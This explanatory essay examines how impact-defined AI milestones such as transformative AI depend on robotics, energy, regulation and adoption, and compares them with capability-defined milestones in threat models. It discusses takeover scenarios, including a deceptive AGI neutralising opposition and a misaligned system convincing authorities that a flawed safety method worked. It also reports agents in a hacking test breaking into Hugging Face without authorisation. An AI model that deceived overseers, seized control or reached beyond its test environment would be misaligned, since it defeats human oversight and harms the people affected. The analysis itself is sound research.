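# How AI milestones defined by impact depend on robotics, energy, regulation and adoption speed

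## AI milestones, threat models and the inputs outside the system

An AI milestone is a named stage in the development of artificial intelligence. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Researchers forecast when AI will reach these milestones, companies and governments tie precautions to them, and people who study AI catastrophes use them to mark when one would become possible.

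Some AI milestones are defined by what a system can do, such as the tests it can pass, and others by its effect on the world. Transformative AI, for example, is AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody can establish that by examining a system in a laboratory, because a change of that size also requires machines for the physical work, electricity for the computers, laws that permit the new uses and people willing to adopt them. The same system could therefore be transformative under some conditions but not others. This matters most when an argument about danger relies on the milestone, because the argument then depends on assumptions about robots and power stations that its author may not have stated.

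### Threat models and prerequisites

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. In *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, Dougherty and Pfau follow the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in dividing this account into two parts. A development model explains how people get to AGI, and a risk model explains how AGI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

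The development model ends with AGI and the risk model begins with it, so Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, asks that both use the same notion of AGI. Suppose the development model explains how a company could come to own a system that writes software better than any engineer, while the risk model begins with a system that runs mines and factories. Calling both systems AGI can hide the difference between them. Even if each part is right, the threat model fails because nothing in it explains how the first system leads to the second.

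A prerequisite is a condition that, according to a threat model, must hold before the harm can happen. Meeting it is not enough to cause the harm, and failing to meet it rules out only the path that this threat model describes. If the prerequisite is too strict, people relax while the danger is already present. If it is too loose, they raise the alarm over systems that could not yet do the harm, and have a harder time getting others to listen later.

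Ajeya Cotra (2026), in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gives an unusually explicit prerequisite for AI systems to cause human extinction. She calls it a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She argues that AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would fail too, because nobody would maintain the power grid. The claim is slightly more cautious in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, where self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement" for AI systems to carry out full human extinction.

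That prerequisite applies only to its own threat model. Cotra allows that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks, so takeover does not require self-sufficiency. Not every mass killing would require it either, because a human attacker need not care what happens to the chips afterward. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, gives one such example of transformative AI, in which a malicious actor uses advanced AI to make and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone.

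People often say "this could happen once we have X" and put a broad milestone in the place of X, because one name replaces a long list of conditions and forecasters can put a date on it. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, observes in an essay on the term AGI that people use it to predict a phase change, with the world one way now and another way after AGI. Using one term for all this worked tolerably well while AI was far from meeting any definition. But AI's abilities have turned out to be jagged, strong at some tasks and weak at others, so a system may meet one definition long before it meets the next. Toner counts serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, alongside other people's estimates that it was still a decade or more away.

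To address this, she proposes naming the milestone that will trigger the change and explaining why. For example, fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Self-sufficient AI could dispense with people because it would no longer need them for energy or chips. Readers can then check whether the milestone has to come before the change.

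The field has done little of this checking. *Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review still under way by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, warns that researchers and policymakers may be working with "different or unexamined threat models". Two people can agree that a disaster could follow transformative AI but have different disasters in mind, only one of which involves robots.

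### Milestones of capability and milestones of impact

AI reaches a capability-defined milestone when a system can perform stated tasks to a stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it. One example is outperforming at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is roughly the "Competent" level in the "Levels of AGI" that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. A milestone can also be narrower. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets AGI aside in favour of three dangerous capabilities, in cyberattack, virology and autonomous AI research, on the grounds that a system may threaten national security even if it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

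The standard is hard to state. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, treats DeepMind's levels as the model example of their type. It gives them only partial credit for testability because DeepMind lists requirements for future tests but supplies no tests that someone could run.

AI reaches an impact-defined milestone when it has, or would have, a stated effect on the world. *AGI*, a brief by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of AI that brings world economic growth to 10% a year. Researchers can give a system a virology exam, but they cannot test its effect on world growth that way.

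The phrase "has, or would have" covers a disagreement about whether AI must already have changed society to count as transformative. Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI as AI that "causes" significant, irreversible changes to all of society, so the milestone can't come before the changes. Its literature survey also reports a definition from the research organisation Epoch AI, under which AI is transformative if it would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution once "deployed widely". A system could meet Epoch's definition before it is deployed. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definitions, from which much of this literature descends, contain both kinds of wording.

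Some definitions are hard to place. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which reads like a statement about a system. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues instead that outperforming people at their jobs is a property of the state of the world, since it depends on what organisations let the system do and what they build around it. In their view, a laboratory test of whether a system meets OpenAI's definition would be a category error. Even without accepting that view, one can grant that saying a system "can do the job" often assumes people will arrange things so that it can.

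### What stands between ability and effect

A complementary input is something outside an AI system, such as robots, power, permits or trained staff, that the system's work needs in order to have an effect. Cotra illustrates the idea with farming in another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, and they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to more than the whole crop because each input is nearly useless without the other. For the same reason, there may be no single answer to how much of an effect is due to the AI.

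Adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and its wide use. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the same of AI because several stages each limit how fast it can spread. Invention produces a new AI method, innovation turns it into a product, and adoption and diffusion bring the product into working life. Convergence Analysis agrees that there will be a lag between the development of transformative AI and its effect on society, but thinks it could be short because new technologies spread faster than they used to. If the AI consists of autonomous agents, the pace may also depend more on what the agents do than on who chooses to buy them.

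Suppose a system arrives that can do all office work, including keeping accounts, drafting contracts and writing software. Country A has spare electric power and light licensing rules, so data centres go up quickly and firms may let the system file a tax return or approve a loan without a human signature. Country B's grid has no room for new data centres, and its law requires a licensed person to carry out or check all legal, financial and medical work.

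After some years, office work in Country A has changed completely, and the change has spread to everything that depends on offices. In Country B, the same staff do the same jobs, with the system as a useful assistant. The software is identical in both countries and would score the same on any test. It met the capability-defined milestone ("can do all office work") in both on the same day. It may also have met the impact-defined milestone ("has transformed the economy") in Country A, but it certainly has not in Country B.

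Firms in Country B could rent the system from data centres in Country A, so the licensing rules might constrain a single country more than the shortage of power does. The world as a whole cannot avoid a power shortage this way. On the first day, the impact-defined milestone would be unmet in both countries, because even in Country A managers have yet to reorganise anything. House building in Country A is also still limited by how fast bricklayers can work, because the scenario doesn't supply any robots.

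There already seems to be a gap between AI's abilities and its effects, though the cause is debatable. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) discusses GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI assembled with the help of hundreds of experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on these tasks, yet AI's economic effects remained muted at the time of writing. Missing complementary inputs and adoption lag could explain this. Epoch AI stresses a simpler possible explanation, that the benchmark may not capture what the jobs really involve, in which case the model was less capable than its score suggested. Researchers have to rule this out before they can infer a bottleneck outside the AI system from a high score and a small economic effect.

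### The four inputs and the question they raise

Robotics, energy, regulation and adoption speed are the four inputs that matter most for these milestones. Robotics limits a system's impact wherever the work is physical, because a system that can design a factory still needs machines, or people following its instructions, to build one. Energy limits how many copies of a system can run at once, and so how much work it can do in total. Regulation determines which tasks people may hand over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of medical research, where a system cannot do the whole job unless society allows it to run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not do. Adoption speed determines how soon organisations start using the system and rebuild their work around it once the machines, power and permission are in place.

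The inputs depend on one another, since robots draw electricity and a new power line needs a permit. People also disagree about how far the inputs lie outside the AI system, because a capable enough system might design the robots and help run the power plants. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argue that many limits on AI's power are external to the systems, and that AI cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. Much of the disagreement about how to define milestones stems from this dispute. If capable AI soon brings about the other inputs it needs, milestones defined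 by capability and by impact will fall close together, and the choice between them will matter little. Otherwise, decades may separate them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats capability, deployment and transformation as separate stages, and notes that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may for some time keep a system inside the organisation that built it.

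Anyone who writes a threat model with an AI milestone as a prerequisite has to decide whether that milestone should include robotics, energy, regulation and adoption speed, exclude them, or hold them fixed.

Some would define an AI milestone by its effects, so that robots, power, law and adoption all help determine whether AI has reached it. Others would define it by what the system can do and leave the state of the world to the threat model. A third group would define it by the effects the system would have in a specified world, for example one with today's robots, power grids and laws, so that only a change in the system can change whether the milestone has been reached.

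## The case for defining the milestone by its effects

Much of the practice of defining an AI milestone by its effects goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and had to specify which AI it meant. Karnofsky (2016) explains the choice in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Funders judge a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply. Karnofsky sorted possible AI systems the same way, setting aside questions such as whether a machine could be conscious. He then asked which historical developments had mattered most and whether AI could compare with them. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions because he believes both permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

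Defining the milestone by its effects includes systems that a test of general ability would miss. Karnofsky imagines AI that speeds up progress in a few important sciences but is limited elsewhere, and AI that makes surveillance far more powerful by greatly reducing the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. Either might change the world as much as AGI would, even if it couldn't match people at most mental work and so didn't count as AGI. He wanted to include such systems partly because their benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human in nearly every field) and still deserve a funder's attention. His forecast also relied on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which don't require copying most of what a human brain does.

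People who write threat models have a similar reason to want a broad term. A threat model limited to AGI might exclude a surveillance system that ended political freedom across half the world.

### Two kinds of definition in one post

Karnofsky's first definition, which he calls rough, is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he adds a second, more detailed definition, which a technology can meet by fitting any one of three descriptions:

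- AI systems that could perform all the functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

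Only the description of surveillance and weapons is clearly about effects. The description of jobs defines the milestone by capability, with a cost limit, so a system could meet it without anyone ever using it. The description of scientists combines capability and effects, since it begins with what the systems are "capable of" and ends with a judgment that historians might need decades to make.

Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. If every government banned a system that could do most jobs, the system would meet the second definition, but no transition would follow. Conversely, suppose AI that always needs human partners helps them invent a new source of energy, which then remakes the economy. The AI meets the first definition because it set off the transition. It may not meet the second, because it couldn't do the research unaided and the energy source was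 the main driver.

He does think that anything meeting the second definition would quite likely meet the first, but this assumes that people will put such systems to use. His post gives at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and he works from the second definition wherever his forecasts need detail. So although his is the best-known milestone in the field defined by impact, he relied heavily on abilities to estimate its date.

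The mixture of effects and capabilities has lasted. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Transformative AI* defines the term by the effects AI would have and contrasts it with AGI and superintelligence, which it defines by specific capabilities. The entry then quotes Karnofsky's more detailed definition, which opens with a capability.

Someone who favours defining the milestone by its effects can still make sense of this by treating the abilities as grounds for expecting the transition, and the transition itself as what the term means. Karnofsky's discussion of surveillance fits that reading. He says that whether a leap in surveillance would count as transformative depends on the details of how it played out, so two identical surveillance systems could differ in whether they count.

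### How large an effect, and when it counts

Effects arrive late, which is an obvious difficulty for this kind of definition. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) deals with this in a footnote. The paper mainly corrects a misunderstanding about size, because readers kept confusing the term with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business reports. Muehlhauser charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

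In the footnote he claims a decent chance that AI developments will have more or less "locked in" an impact of that size within the next few decades. He isn't predicting that the impact itself will occur by then. He suggests that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen.

This allows a definition by effects to give a date before the effect shows up in growth statistics, but that date is very hard to check. An observer in 1810 could hardly have confirmed that the outcome was settled, and even two centuries later Muehlhauser says only that it "may have been". The date also still depends on conditions outside AI, because an impact is locked in only if no law, war or power shortage could stop it.

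Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has made clear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" means. They propose three grades of transformation, all of which require practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. The grades differ in how many parts of life change (breadth) and how large the changes are (extremity).

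| Grade | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, often with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

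Karnofsky's "transformative" therefore corresponds to their top grade.

Irreversibility is a useful criterion for a milestone if the concern is catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so a milestone based on irreversible change measures something closer to that risk than a test of coding skill does.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever brought about a change of the top grade. Such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies. AI could follow the same pattern through many separate systems for language, vision and robotics, none of which would pass a demanding test of general ability. Someone who examined these systems one at a time could miss a transformation that would be visible in their combined effects. This may be the best reason to look at effects, because it doesn't depend on any view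 about how fast AI will improve.

They think existing AI might already be enough for the lowest grade. Wider use of AI surveillance, without further technical advances, could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of the state. Whether it would irreversibly change how governments suppress dissent depends, in their view, more on politics than on technology. A system could then reach the milestone years after its release, with no change to its software.

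All three grades nevertheless refer to AI's "potential" for such change, since nobody can be sure in advance what a given system will bring about. This wording lets people apply the grades before the change happens. But a system has potential only under some conditions, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not specify them.

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) chooses his threshold with planning in mind. He calls AI transformative when it is capable enough that civilisation changes dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its aims conflicted with people's), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. These examples also mix definitions, since the first concerns what AI could do and the other two concern what it has done.

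Ord picks this point because people would often want their plans to pay off before it, and plans that pay off later are likely to be disrupted. For example, he thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation makes sense only if the world changes on that date, because a model passing an exam wouldn't by itself make a book less valuable.

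His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He accepts that the threshold is vague, and compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't name the moment they enter the cloud, but it is still sensible for them to rope themselves together beforehand. He grants that such concepts become much less useful close to the boundary. This is a weakness in a prerequisite, because people most need to know whether it has been met when they are near it.

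### Why benefit and risk might both wait for deployment

Karnofsky and Ord give reasons for caring about effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain how those effects come about, through a chain that runs from invention to innovation to adoption and diffusion. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the chain with an example from law. Creating the next large language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

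In slides on the theory, Narayanan matches each stage with a different kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure the methods, and uplift studies measure how much a product helps the people who use it. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators show whether organisations have adapted. Passing the bar exam is evidence only about a model's methods because, as he points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

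*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues mainly that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This is nearly obvious for benefits, since a system that can design drugs cures nobody until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to harm. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) summarize their 2024 argument about misuse by comparing trying to build an AI model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. If the danger depends on how people use AI, they should look for it there, and they have many opportunities to prevent it between development and widespread use.

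In the guide, they describe capability thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient" for impact, and they plan an early warning system to detect when AI agents cross them. On this account, capability tests are useful as a warning of possible impact, even though crossing a threshold may not be enough to cause it.

The latest statement of the view, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, is more guarded than the earlier ones. He calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, but argues that no milestone a company could reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. However, he says the framework applies only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. In their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor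 had said that their argument would hold even with self-improvement. The new wording reads like a concession. It allows for a case in which events in a lab might largely determine what happens outside it, though Narayanan adds that he isn't losing much sleep over the possibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account also only partly supports an impact-defined milestone. They expect the effects to build up over decades, at different speeds for different uses, so they give no date on which AI becomes transformative. Their account mostly supports tracking adoption instead of waiting for any threshold.

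Slow adoption also doesn't establish that AI is safe. The guide separates its economic argument, that better capabilities won't overcome the barriers to diffusion, from its safety argument, that people can control AI without first aligning it. It says a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. For example, someone could agree that offices will take thirty years to reorganise around AI and still expect a catastrophe within five years.

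### Room to intervene

Another argument for defining the milestone by its effects is that this makes forecasts more useful for planning. Suppose a government wants to know how long it has to prepare for dangerous AI. After a company finishes a powerful system, the government can still forbid some uses, license others or order the company to withdraw it. It continues to have such opportunities until AI is widely impactful. The government therefore needs a forecast of the date of wide impact, and anything that delays adoption gives it longer to prepare. Forecasting only the date of invention would understate the time left.

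The argument works for harms that occur only once a technology is widely used. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that getting rid of electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because so much of society, including health care and trade, depends on it. Such dependence grows with adoption. In a threat model where people come to rely on AI systems so heavily that switching them off would cause serious harm, intervening becomes harder as use spreads, so the date of wide use is a reasonable one to watch.

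Nuclear weapons are a weaker precedent for defining the milestone by its effects, because they changed warfare irreversibly even though only a few states have ever owned them. Similarly, one group with access to one AI system may be enough to make a virus and attack with it. A system that improved itself very quickly and achieved its goals soon after its creation wouldn't need customers either. In that case, the date of development would be the right one to forecast.

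Supporters of the argument can reply that nobody has made an obviously convincing case for such a fast takeover. That is a fair reply to someone who is certain one will happen, but a planner has to consider the consequences of being wrong in either direction. A government that prepares for harm at the date of development will have acted too early, and perhaps wasted money, if the harm comes only with wide use, but preparing for the date of wide use will leave it too late if the harm comes sooner.

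Muehlhauser's footnote raises a problem within the effects view. If an impact can be locked in before it is realised, people can become unable to change the outcome while the visible effects are still small. A reformer who waited for the industrial revolution to show up in the statistics might have started decades after 1810. The room-to-intervene argument therefore favours the date when the effect becomes settled over the date when it becomes widespread. That earlier date is close to what some writers call the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and it could come before deployment.

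### Whether dependence on the world is a defect

Critics can object that defining a milestone by its effects seems a strange way to measure a technology, because it makes the milestone depend on things that have nothing to do with the AI. The same office software transforms Country A and leaves Country B much as it was, so a parliament could delay the milestone or bring it forward by changing a licensing law.

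People who define milestones by effects deliberately make them depend on conditions outside the AI, because harm depends on those conditions too. Suppose the threat is that AI systems will take over lending and an error they all share will bring down the banks. Country A, where the software approves loans by itself, is in much more danger than Country B, where a licensed person must check each loan and might catch the error. A milestone defined by capability would be reached on the same day for both countries, whereas one defined by impact could be reached in Country A but not in Country B. The impact-defined milestone also draws legislators' attention to the licensing law, which may be the easiest thing to change.

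Defining a milestone only by the size of AI's effects makes it hard to tell good effects from bad. In his slides, Narayanan urges governments to invest in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as workforce training and energy infrastructure. This investment may bring the benefits of AI, and with them the milestone, sooner without bringing a catastrophe any closer. Anyone whose threat model uses "transformative AI" as a warning sign would count that success as a step toward disaster.

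The reply about Country B also assumes that the milestone and the harm depend on the same conditions. They do in the banking example, because the rule that keeps AI from transforming lending also protects the banks. But an AI system that attacks the electricity grid would need neither a licence to practise accountancy nor customers in Country B. It could attack while the country's offices were still running as they always had, so the unmet milestone would be no reason to think the country was safe.

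## The case for defining the milestone by capability alone

An AI system could attack the electricity grid before AI has transformed the economy. Because of this possibility, some people define milestones only by what a system can do, and leave adoption, law and the economy to the threat model. The ability to cause a harm is a prerequisite for that harm, whereas economic transformation could come before or after it.

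### Growth and danger as separate effects

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues against one measure of impact, the growth of the world economy. He writes that the standard definition of transformative AI at the time seemed to be Cotra's, which was software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. He had also heard people say that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already have had massive economic uses.

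Kokotajlo thinks forecasts should aim at the point of no return instead. It could come when a company deploys a misaligned system, when the system finishes training, or years earlier if less advanced systems had already made things go badly wrong. He speaks of a day for convenience, but expects people to lose influence over the future gradually.

He starts from the claim that faster world growth would be an effect of AI capabilities. Something else could cause it in principle, such as fusion power or space mining, but he finds that very unlikely within about twenty years. A point of no return brought on by AI would be an effect of AI capabilities too. The two effects may require different abilities, though, and each takes some time to follow once the abilities exist. Kokotajlo makes the argument in prose, but symbols make it easier to follow:

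- date of faster growth = *G* + *g*
- date of the point of no return = *P* + *p*

Here *G* and *P* are the dates on which AI gains the abilities needed for each effect, and *g* and *p* are the lags that follow. Suppose the abilities for faster growth arrive in 2030 and take eight years to show up in the statistics, while the abilities for a takeover arrive in 2034 and take one year. The point of no return then comes in 2035, three years before growth picks up, even though the abilities for growth came first. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two effects to coincide. They have to show that both sets of abilities arrive at about the same time and that the lags are similar.

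This much is neutral about which date comes first, and he grants that growth might speed up years before the point of no return. He thinks the reverse is more likely, mainly because *p* could be short:

- Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction.
- New products need testing and factories, and must compete with established firms. Wars can be quicker, and Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
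- A misaligned system might not need an army. If only a small group is calling for more safeguards, it might be enough to persuade the authorities that a defective safety method had worked.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market, so that growth stays low while the technology improves.

He later added that regulation could keep AI out of the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules, a possibility he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes a milder version, in which governments block AI from changing housing or medicine and the world has very strong AI tools without everybody becoming rich. Country B's licensing law similarly lengthens *g* and may not affect *p*.

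### Two scenarios in which growth misleads

Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo would instead judge takeoff by what the world is like just before the point of no return. He considers it slower the more of these conditions hold: small failures give warning, the leading AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, progress is spread over many projects, and the world is already changing in strange ways.

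In his first scenario, takeoff is slow by his standard, but growth jumps suddenly. New technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. A deceptive AGI (one that only appears to share its developers' aims) needs much less time, because it only has to neutralise its opposition. The point of no return therefore passes while growth is normal, even though profitable weaker systems have already alarmed everyone and there have been plenty of warnings. By the time the older inventions spread, far more advanced technology has arrived as well, and annual growth goes from 3% to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between.

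In his second scenario, takeoff is fast but growth rises slowly. A government partners with a leading technology company, takes over the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, but worse at handling objects. It is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, so the point of no return soon passes. But it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and it still has to obtain more computing power and overcome the restrictions placed on it. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

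A government that relied on growth figures would get no warning in the first scenario and false comfort in the second. Kokotajlo offers no evidence that either will happen, but he is answering people who treat growth as a reliable sign of how close the danger is, so he only needs both to be plausible.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo also argues from history. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated to 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. In his reading, people outside the West had passed something like a point of no return at least 150 years before anything unusual appeared in the statistics.

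He warns against relying heavily on the analogy and says he takes seriously an objection to it that Christiano raised. The analogy also gives the capability view less support than it needs, because it counts against growth as the measure of impact but not against other measures. The conquest itself changed the world enormously, and Europeans used ships and guns on a large scale to achieve it. Someone who defined the milestone by irreversible change, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do, could have said it was met long before 1850.

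In the version of the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo answers three objections. The first is that every measure is imperfect and growth is at least concrete. He would rather have a vague definition of what matters than a precise one of something else, and he expects that people can find better proxies. The second is that major commercial uses of AI will surely come before the point of no return, so forecasters could watch the value of AI companies. He largely agrees, and considers the market value of the leading projects a significantly better proxy than world output. The third is that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. He answers that faster growth might require automating about 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then AI could probably do enough to make at least one disaster possible.

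Christiano was still unconvinced when they discussed the essay. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy each generation and speed up the economy before a substantially better one existed. In other words, he expected *g* to be short, in which case growth would give some warning. But Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, cited economic research on steam engines, electric dynamos and computers, which suggests that a major technology can at first reduce output while firms pay to reorganise around it.

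The same reasoning also limits capability milestones. If *p* is unknown, knowing when AI gains the dangerous abilities gives only the earliest date for the harm they make possible, not the date of the point of no return. His argument suits the capability view, even though he was writing about something else, because a prerequisite only has to set that earliest date.

### Potential, not deployment

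The best-known statement of how to define a milestone by capability alone is Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It examines nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them, including "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, a system that demonstrably performs the required tasks to the required standard should be enough to count as AGI. Deployment is therefore not needed if the definition asks for AI that is capable of replacing a certain amount of human labour, rather than AI that has already replaced it.

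Morris and colleagues favour defining the milestone by capability alone because requiring deployment adds non-technical hurdles, such as legal, social, ethical and safety concerns. They make the same criticism of OpenAI's "economically valuable work", since a system might be able to do such work but never realise its economic value because of the law or public opposition. Defining the milestone by capability also helps with safety, because nobody should have to release a system to find out whether it is dangerous. They suggest testing dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems.

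They treat capability as only one factor in risk. They write that capabilities "provide prerequisites for AI risks", but that the interface, the task, the setting and the user also affect the risk. They therefore add a separate scale for autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts by itself. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. METR's brief on AGI also separates capability from its effects. It uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, and treats the effect on jobs as an open question that depends partly on adoption and regulation.

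*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, still uses this principle, together with Morris and colleagues' condition that the tasks should have value in the real world. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, also focuses on what a system can accomplish, whatever its inner workings. It divides human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, without taking adoption into account.

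Burnell and colleagues treat tests of real deployments as a separate exercise, meant to inform deployment decisions and predict economic effects. They admit that researchers have not yet shown how the ten faculties relate to performance on practical tasks. Someone using the framework for a threat model would have to establish that link, since a system with a high score for reasoning may still be unable to break into a bank.

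Even deciding where a system ends and its surroundings begin takes some judgment. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system together with its built-in tools, so the same model can score differently depending on the software around it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as expert in theory but perhaps only competent in practice, because most people struggled to write good instructions for it.

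### Agents that reached outside their test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke without authorisation into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and OpenAI both published reports on the incident.

The break-in did not depend on adoption. The agents needed no customers, licence or office reorganised around them, so a milestone based on wide use would not have captured it. In Kokotajlo's terms, the lag between having an ability and causing unauthorised effects with it can be so short that the effects occur during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when people deploy AI also fits this case poorly, unless a test that affects systems outside its environment counts as deployment.

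The incident still fell far short of a catastrophe. People could investigate it and intervene afterwards, and the agents depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Taking over a country would require much more than breaking into a company's systems, and the incident provides no estimate of how long the remaining steps would take. However, it does weaken one reassurance in the capability view. Morris and colleagues hoped that sandboxes would let people measure dangerous potential safely, but in this case the test itself led to the break-in.

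### Forecasts that leave out adoption

AI Impacts, a research group, applies the same principle to forecasting in its surveys of AI researchers. It tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. One group estimates when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimates when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

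In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first milestone (every task) by 2047 and of the second (every occupation) by 2116. In the newest survey, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, those dates moved to 2042 and 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The gap between the two milestones narrowed from 69 years to 56.

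Neither question asks about adoption, so those 56 years shouldn't be read as the time society needs to adopt the technology. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap from the 2023 survey as evidence that the wording of a question strongly affects the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, which would mean they were thinking about permission despite the instructions. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the newest survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

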